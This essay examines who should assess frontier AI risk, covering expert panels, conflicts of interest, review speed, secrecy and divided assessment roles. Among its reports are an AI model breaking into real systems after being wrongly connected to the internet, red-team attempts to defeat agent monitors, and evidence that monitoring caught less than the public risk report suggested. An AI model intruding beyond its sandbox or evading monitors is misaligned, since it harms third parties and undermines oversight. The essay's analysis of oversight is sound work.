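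Kahl is more critical of one expert holding several positions. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government. The government awarded a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the institute he founded, to employ people to work on the report. He sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, another organisation he founded. The government says the board plays no part in choosing grants. He also sits on the European Union's scientific panel on AI. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but asks whether any institution has considered how these roles affect one another.

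If one influential scientist works on a British report, a European panel and a UN panel, the same warning from all three amounts to somewhere between one and three independent opinions. A minister may still count it as three.

Independence from governments is a separate issue. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more influence over nominations, but richer countries strongly opposed this during the negotiations. Governments do have a say in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary of its reports line by line. This gives them a reason to accept the result, but also a chance to weaken it.

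### Choosing between remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Tucker and colleagues compare how three organisations practise it. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend the European agency's approach for the UN panel. It would let journalists and rivals check the declarations, though it might put off some candidates who value their privacy.

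Disclosing a bias does not remove it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the guessers did not correct for it enough. An AI panel that published its members' interests and changed nothing else could get worse advice from them.

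Recusal goes further, because members take no part in decisions where they have a conflict. A Google DeepMind employee could answer factual questions about how the company tests its models, then leave while the others judged whether the tests were good enough. This would work for a panel of 40 with four company employees, but not for a panel of evaluators who all depended on the same few donors, because every member would have to leave. For that problem, Tucker and colleagues suggest a common fund, so that no donor can connect a contribution to a particular piece of work.

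Reserving seats for different interests is popular and lets each group check the others, but it is easy to get wrong because the organiser has to know which groups deserve seats and how many. In South Africa, equal numbers made the panel worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a more careful version for the UN. Companies and civil society would each have a separate council to advise the expert committee, so companies could explain their technology without helping to write the findings. Each working group could include no more than three specialists with ties to industry.

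A lottery takes the choice of members away from the organiser. If 1% of qualified AIDS researchers in 2000 denied the role of HIV, and Mbeki had drawn 30 qualified researchers at random, the chance of including at least one denier would have been about 26%, and the chance of deniers filling half the panel would have been practically zero. However, a lottery reproduces whatever is wrong with the pool. If 80% of the people qualified to evaluate AI models had ties to the industry, a random panel of 40 would have about 32 members with such ties. A lottery among citizens avoids that problem, but the citizens chosen would depend on whoever briefs them.

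Publishing dissent makes it harder for a majority to hide an inconvenient objection, and for a captured minority to water down a conclusion in private. But South Africa's panel published its disagreement in a way that made a handful of deniers seem to represent half of all scientists. A useful record would show how many members held each view, what evidence they relied on, what would change their minds, and how common the view was among researchers outside the panel. Each member could also publish their risk estimate beside their declaration of interests, so that anyone who distrusted the company employees' estimates could recalculate the average without them.

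## Whether delay and secrecy rule out wider review

Even a well-chosen, independent panel is little use if it reports after the decision or cannot see the evidence. AI companies decide quickly and keep much of their safety evidence confidential. For some decisions about AI, but not all, critics of wide participation are therefore right to argue that only insiders and a few trusted specialists could assess a model in time.

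### The pace of releases and the pace of review

In the summer of 2026, a reviewer covering only OpenAI and Anthropic would have had three major models to study in about three months. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between those dates, some time after 15 July, so it probably came no more than about ten weeks before Opus 5.5.

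International scientific panels work far more slowly, as the cycle lengths in Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations show.

| Panel | Time for each assessment | Models one company would release meanwhile, at one every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (IPCC) | Six to seven years | More than 30 |
| Biodiversity (IPBES) | About three years | About 16 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | One year | About 5 |

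The longer cycles leave time for extensive review. Governments help choose the questions and comment on drafts, while the experts keep control of the evidence and the drafting. Each round of review gives people outside the writing team another chance to catch mistakes. Some of the time doesn't improve accuracy, though, since governments have found it harder to approve IPCC reports as climate change has become more politicised. Climate scientists can also wait longer, because carbon dioxide will trap heat in the same way seven years from now. An AI assessment on that schedule would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

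The UN panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its yearly reports, and these briefs get less scientific scrutiny. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July, so a large international panel can produce a preliminary report in four months, though not a judgement on a particular model.

### Hours, weeks and years

If staff discover at night that a model in training has reached the open internet, they have hours to act, and no panel can meet in that time. They can usually reverse a halt with little loss, but they may not be able to undo the harm from letting the model run. Whoever is on duty should therefore be able to stop it without anyone else's approval, while the decision to restart can wait until more people can take part. Outsiders can help by discussing beforehand what should trigger a halt and by examining afterwards what happened.

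A decision to release a model usually allows some weeks for review, which is enough time for specialists who already know the subject to do useful work. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later that year another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Newcomers would find it much harder to do useful work in three weeks, since even NASA's one-day forums took preparation.

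Outside reviews of whole risk reports have taken longer. Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, and METR's reviews of two parts of it followed 67 and 83 days later. By then Anthropic had newer models, so the reviews could influence only later decisions. Even a review finished before a model's public release could come too late for some dangers. Markus Brinsa, a commentator on AI, points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that a model may be helping to build its successor inside the company while the public knows only the previous generation.

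Waiting can make a review more accurate by giving reviewers more evidence. METR found the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Anthropic had, for example, counted one missing survey answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. But by May there had been further tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field of research, so METR agreed with the conclusion, months after the model had come into use.

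Wide groups have the most time to contribute when an organisation sets a risk threshold, because the threshold should last for years. Ziosi and colleagues explain that an organisation decides at the planning stage whom to consult, how to measure failure and how much risk to accept. A citizens' panel could spend six months discussing how much risk is acceptable without delaying a release. Assessors would then only have to compare the next model with a limit the panel had already discussed.

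Thresholds agreed in advance save time only if they last. Anthropic updated two of its thresholds between February and August 2026, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, since AI is changing too quickly for scientists to reach a stable consensus. But a company that can rewrite a threshold within six months is not firmly bound by it, and a panel that had approved the old one would have to start its review again.

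People also have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The dispute was apparently about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic publicly said this had "not yet" happened, while the private version of the report gave a best estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

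When a measurement is that close to the limit, whoever interprets it makes the decision. A panel could prevent this by also agreeing what to do in doubtful cases, for example by treating a limit as crossed unless assessors are 90% sure it has not been.

A standing panel would save time in another way, because its members would need to learn the subject only once. Members who served for two years could skip the preparatory weekends used in Danish consensus conferences and go straight to the new evidence about each model. Organisers would have to replace some of them each year to keep the panel representative.

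### When haste costs time

Supporters of wider review can reply that a quick decision may take longer in the end if someone has to correct it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. The company had tested Claude's hacking abilities and told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.

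To disclose three break-ins quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in the first search, and found nothing else as serious. Publishing the first results was still worthwhile, because the victims of the three break-ins learned about them sooner. But preparing evidence for an outsider led Anthropic to find a mistake it had missed when working alone and in a hurry.

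A technically sound decision can also waste time if the public rejects it. In 1995 Shell had the British government's permission to sink the Brent Spar installation, but it gave up the plan after protests and boycotts and had to find another way to dispose of it. Earlier consultation might have saved some of that effort. This argument is stronger for governments and for projects that protesters can stop. An AI company can release a model in an afternoon without anyone's consent, and if it publishes the model for anyone to download, protests cannot undo the release.

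The possibility of a serious mistake is a good reason to consult people early, but not every consultation will save time, because sometimes the people consulted will approve what the company was going to do anyway.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety evidence confidential: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both reasons are reasonable. A detailed account of how a model got past a company's monitoring, for example, would help anyone trying to do it again. But outsiders cannot check evidence they never see, and they cannot easily tell which reason led a company to withhold it.

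Anthropic's August risk report shows how much this can matter. The public version ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals. In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared other material as well as its drafts.

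Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

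Readers of the public version could still judge whether Anthropic's eight claims, if true, justified a rating of "low". They could also weigh the limitations it listed, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. But they would have overestimated the monitoring without knowing it. Suppose the public evidence suggested that monitoring would catch 90% of a model's harmful actions, and the withheld examples suggested 60%. Monitoring would then miss four times as many harmful actions as readers expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the public report closely, was reassured only because he presumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst.

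In this case the withheld examples did not change the overall rating, because the reviewers' agreement was based on the models' limited abilities. That reason weakens as models become more capable. If keeping risk low comes to depend more on safeguards, evidence about how well they perform will matter more, and readers who see only the favourable evidence could be seriously misled.

### What vetted reviewers and summaries lose

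In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and the team learned more than earlier reviewers had. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Withholding such information could serve safety, since faster competitors would leave less time for precautions, but it also protects Anthropic's business.

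The public therefore saw the conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An economist or statistician outside the company might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, but had no access to it.

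Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of AI agents that broke into the website Hugging Face, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that readers may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their scientific judgement. Published evidence also lets other companies copy safety measures that work and outsiders see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The Hugging Face investigators published an account of their methods but not their code.

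A short statement about the redactions can partly make up for the information readers lose to secrecy. METR said that, except where noted, no information redacted from its four-company pilot assessment was important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's decisions about what to redact in its March review of the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of the October review at least learned that the hidden examples made the monitoring look worse, so they could lower their opinion of it, though they did not know by how much.

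Vetted reviewers may also lack the power to act on what they find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The second problem is more serious because money could pay for more staff, but only a law or a binding contract could stop a company from withdrawing access after an unwelcome finding.

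Sharing secrets with more people also makes a leak more likely. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach its internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near-misses. If each person with access had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% for a team of six and 33% for a panel of 40. This is a strong reason to keep the most dangerous details within a small group, whatever its members' professions.

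Outsiders can answer many of the questions they are best placed to answer without secret information. A hospital manager can estimate how long the wards could operate if the computer network failed, without knowing how a model might break into it. Citizens can discuss whether a 1% chance of a disaster is acceptable without learning how anyone would cause one. But they need an honest estimate of the chance and of how uncertain it is, and they depend on the people who have seen the evidence to provide it.

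## Arrangements that give different groups different tasks

If different people handle different stages of an assessment, who counts as an expert depends on the stage. Model testers can measure what a model does, but they have no special knowledge of how many people would misuse it, and neither they nor forecasters can say how much danger the public should accept. People arguing about who counts as an expert often assume that one panel carries out the whole assessment.

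Dividing the work this way also eases the problems of dilution, secrecy and delay, because citizens who discuss an acceptable limit do not have to estimate probabilities, see dangerous details or meet before every release. But earlier disputes over risk suggest that the groups cannot simply work in sequence, each handing its results to the next.

### Analysis and deliberation

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, proposes combining the work of different groups by alternating between analysis and deliberation. It defines analysis as answering factual questions with rigorous methods that other experts can repeat. It defines deliberation as discussion, reflection and persuasion, through which people raise issues, understand them better and reach decisions. People discuss what to analyse, the analysts report the facts they find, and the next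 discussion may lead them to look for more.

Earlier American practice was more linear. The Red Book, a report the same council published in 1983, treated describing a risk for decision-makers as the last step of an assessment, in which scientists summarised their finished results and added very little judgement. The 1996 committee thought this left the most important discussion too late, because analysts also have to "get the right science", meaning they must study the questions on which the decision depends.

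The committee's example of a failure was the search for a place to bury American nuclear waste. The government spent billions of dollars studying whether waste would leak from proposed underground sites, eventually concentrating on Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Many specialists came to think the site might be acceptable, but most Nevadans did not. Opponents asked why Nevada, which had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site, should take everyone else's waste, a question that studies of leaks could not settle.

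In a more successful case, the Environmental Protection Agency asked interested groups in 1992 and 1993 to negotiate limits on the by-products of disinfectants in drinking water. The negotiators found they knew too little about untreated water in different regions to compare the risks. They proposed a provisional limit and a rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and agreed to reconsider the limit a few years later. A government could do the same for AI models by setting a provisional limit and requiring companies to gather the evidence for a better one.

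These cases show that the procedure is workable, but they are weak evidence that it makes estimates more accurate. *Understanding Risk* admitted that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that there was no clear definition of success.

The committee gave three reasons for including people who are not specialists: governments need the consent of the governed, other people know things that specialists do not, and taking part may reduce conflict and build trust. Each reason supports inviting different people. Consent requires representation for everyone at risk, while the second reason applies only to people who have knowledge that specialists lack. An organiser who cared mainly about trust might invite the people most likely to protest, but that is a poor way to find people who can improve an assessment.

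*Understanding Risk* puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude affected people from a step in the process. But the committee did not expect everyone to take part in every step. Representatives can speak for larger groups, and agencies can handle routine decisions with a standard procedure that a wide group has discussed once and reviews from time to time. Such a procedure is probably the only option that would suit a company releasing a new model every ten weeks.

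### Habermas's three models

Hennen summarises three models of the relationship between science and politics that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described in the 1960s. In the decisionistic model, politicians choose goals on the basis of power and interests, and scientists tell them what means are available. In the technocratic model, experts settle everything, because every political question supposedly has a factual answer. Hennen argues that both models wrongly assume that facts can be separated from values. Habermas preferred a pragmatist model, in which politicians and scientists keep questioning each other in front of an informed public. They check whether a goal is feasible and worth what it would take to achieve, and they judge new knowledge and technology by what people value.

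A strict division of labour resembles the decisionistic model. It assumes that people can decide what they want before they know what is possible, and that analysts can then work without further guidance. Collins and Evans's separation of technical and political phases has the same weakness if the people in one phase never talk to those in the other.

Suppose a citizens' panel decides that a model's safeguard may fail at most once in a million attempts to bypass it. The testers have time for 3,000 attempts. If the safeguard holds every time, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts, because the upper limit on the failure rate after n successes is roughly 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure. The panel, not the testers, has the authority to decide whether to accept weaker evidence, ask for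 more testing or oppose the release, but it needs the testers to explain the difficulty before it can choose sensibly.

Habermas acknowledged that his preferred model required conditions that did not exist, especially an informed public debate, and he treated it as an ideal to guide practice. Secrecy makes the model even harder to achieve for AI. Having a small group of citizens meet repeatedly with the testers would be more realistic than holding a debate among the whole public.

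### A release decision in five stages

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help people misuse biology, and must decide whether to release it.

| Stage | Who has the knowledge | Who has a stake | Who can object | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Company staff, biologists, public-health officials | People an outbreak could reach; researchers and patients who might benefit | Representatives of both groups, before testing starts | The chosen question and the rejected ones |
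| Identifying routes to harm | Biologists, model testers, laboratory and hospital staff | The same people, and laboratories facing new rules | Anyone who knows of a missing route | General routes in public; dangerous details in a restricted version |
| Estimating likelihood and severity | Testers, biologists, forecasters, security analysts | Anyone who will rely on the figures | Specialists with access to the evidence | Assumptions, ranges and individual estimates |
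| Judging what is acceptable | Specialists can explain the consequences but have no special authority | Everyone who bears the risk or loses a benefit | Citizens' panel, regulator, company | A limit, set before the results arrive |
| Checking the work | Outside evaluators, statisticians, specialists from other fields | Anyone who will rely on the report | Any reviewer | Objections and the company's replies |

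When framing the question, the company might ask whether its new model helps a novice more than its previous one did. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use several baselines, including human performance, their own earlier models and competitors' models. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10% over the one before, each comparison shows only a small increase, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as at the start. A public-health official might prefer a comparison with a world without such models. A medical researcher might ask what patients lose if the company holds the model back.

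Biologists and model testers know most about how the model could help someone cause an outbreak, but people in other jobs know more about the steps that would follow its advice. Laboratory safety officers know which rules their colleagues skip, and hospital doctors know how quickly they would notice an unusual illness. If the assessors drop a possible route to an outbreak from their list, they should record why, so that someone can correct the decision later.

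Measuring risk requires fewer groups of people than deciding how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues suggest who should work on each unsolved problem in AI risk management. They name only developers, evaluators and researchers for making capability tests valid and repeatable, but they include affected members of the public for defining acceptable risk.

But no single group of specialists can produce the whole estimate. The next table uses invented figures. Each person who tries to cause an outbreak has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model, 3 in 100,000 with it, and 2 in 100,000 with it if the company adds safeguards.

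| People who try each year | Annual risk without the model | With the model | With the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |

Testers and biologists can estimate the chance that each attempt succeeds, but the number of attempts is a question for forecasters and security analysts.

Deciding whether the risk is acceptable requires a limit, like those in other industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear rules under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For the biology model, a citizens' panel could recommend a limit and a government could adopt it. Hennen cites Evans and Plows, who argue that citizens are suited to this kind of work because they have no commitment to either side and can hear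 competing experts as a jury would.

Suppose the limit is an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. If ten people would try, the model fails without safeguards and only just passes with them. If a hundred would try, the risk is ten times the limit even with safeguards. The citizens might then ask the forecasters why they expect ten attempts, or ask the company for better safeguards and a new round of tests. They can do this if analysis and deliberation alternate, but in a strict sequence they could only approve or reject the figure without questioning it.

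At the last stage, outside evaluators can repeat some of the tests, and a reviewer from another field may notice an assumption that all the biologists share. Every reviewer should get a written answer to their comments. Someone the company did not appoint should judge whether the answer is good enough, as a journal editor does. The executive who makes the final decision should sign it and explain any departure from the agreed limit.

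### Who may assess under existing rules

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets formal criteria for a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the European Commission. Members must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and publish their interests. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send a "qualified alert" to the EU's AI Office. The panel cannot stop a model itself, but after an alert the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

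The Act already divides tasks between experts and interested groups by putting industry, civil society and academia in a separate advisory forum. But the forum cannot issue these alerts. The criteria for the panel require expertise in AI, so a hospital manager who noticed a danger would have to persuade someone else to raise it.

American rules are much less detailed. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In December they agreed to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have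 until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

Auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and a company might ask them to help write the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm that helps design safety controls will struggle to review them objectively. Desai also complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check whether the accord contains these definitions.

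Because there are no rules, people argue over individual evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top companies, and that critics single out people at METR for ties to effective altruism. METR replies that it takes no money from leading AI companies. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. A competitor would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to copy what it saw.

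Anthropic's rules require evaluators to have testing experience and no financial interest, and the company also wants evaluators who do not depend on it for their operations. It is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its findings without a company veto, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

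Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which many model testers do not. But according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It is hard to see how an evaluator could be financially independent of a client on that scale.

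| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessors | Required qualifications | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | AI expertise; independence from providers | An alert, after which the Commission can act |
| White House accord | Each company | None defined | Internal team responds; board committee oversees |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Testing expertise; independence | METR can publish, subject to some redactions |

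A draft bill from Anthropic would not require evaluators to have a licence. Licensing could keep out incompetent firms, but it would also let whoever issued the licences exclude awkward critics. One compromise would be to license only the people who sign an official assessment and leave everyone else free to challenge it. Ziosi and colleagues describe remedies that do not depend on licences, including rotating assessors from a regulator's list and a legal right to publish critical findings.

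### Does whoever frames the question control the answer?

Critics of divided tasks can object that whoever writes the question largely decides the answer. *Understanding Risk* gives the example of research on drunk driving. A study that focuses on drivers' behaviour may be entirely accurate, but it draws attention away from the design of cars and roads, which matters just as much.

Giving citizens a task can even be a way to confine them. Hennen describes research by Bora and Hausendorf on official procedures for approving the release of genetically modified organisms. Citizens could take part, but the procedures dealt only with factual claims about risk, while the citizens' main concerns were about values. An AI company could do the same by consulting the public only at the fourth stage, after choosing a baseline that made the risk look small.

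The best reply is to include outsiders at the start and let people at any later stage reopen the question. Another precaution is to discuss the question and the limit before the company spends heavily on training an AI model. In East Liverpool, Ohio, some residents distrusted the risk assessment of a waste incinerator because the definitive analysis would come after construction and test burns. They feared that by then the owners would have invested too much for the government to refuse.

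This reduces the framer's control without removing it, because somebody still has to choose the outsiders. But if the company must publish the questions it rejected, others can at least see what it chose not to study.

### Do values return inside the estimates?

The problem of inductive risk applies within the third stage as well as the fourth. Suppose an estimate depends on five uncertain assumptions, each with two defensible choices, one of which doubles the result. Assessors who always choose the lower figure might report a risk of 0.1%, while equally competent assessors who always choose the higher one would report 3.2%. If citizens had set a limit of 1%, the assessors' choices would still decide whether the model passed.

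This objection is decisive against a strict sequence in which specialists hand over one number, but much weaker if they report the whole range, as Betz recommended. The committee wanted deliberation to help select assumptions wherever the data are insufficient. For the biology model, specialists could find the two or three assumptions that change the result most, and a mixed group could agree how cautious to be about each before anyone knows which choice favours a release. The specialists would still make hundreds of smaller choices alone, and some would reflect their values, but these should not change the decision if the specialists have identified the important assumptions correctly.

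### Who is responsible when tasks are divided?

When several groups share an assessment, each can blame another for a disaster. The testers can say they only measured the model, the citizens that they only recommended a limit, and the directors that they relied on the auditor. People may also work less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

Suppose three reviewers, working independently, would each have a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one of them would find it is about 94% (1 − 0.4³). But if each relied on the others and had only a 25% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would find it would fall to about 58% (1 − 0.75³), slightly lower than for one careful reviewer.

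Anthropic says in its announcement about Accenture that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This is right, since the company makes the final decision, but it means little unless somebody outside the company can penalise it for deciding badly. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that AI companies' work on transparency was good but "only based on their goodwill".

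A law could hold one named executive responsible for the release and each group responsible for its own part. An auditor would be to blame for approving a test without examining it, but not for a limit that turned out to be too generous. Reviewers should submit their findings before they see anyone else's, so none of them can leave the work to the others.
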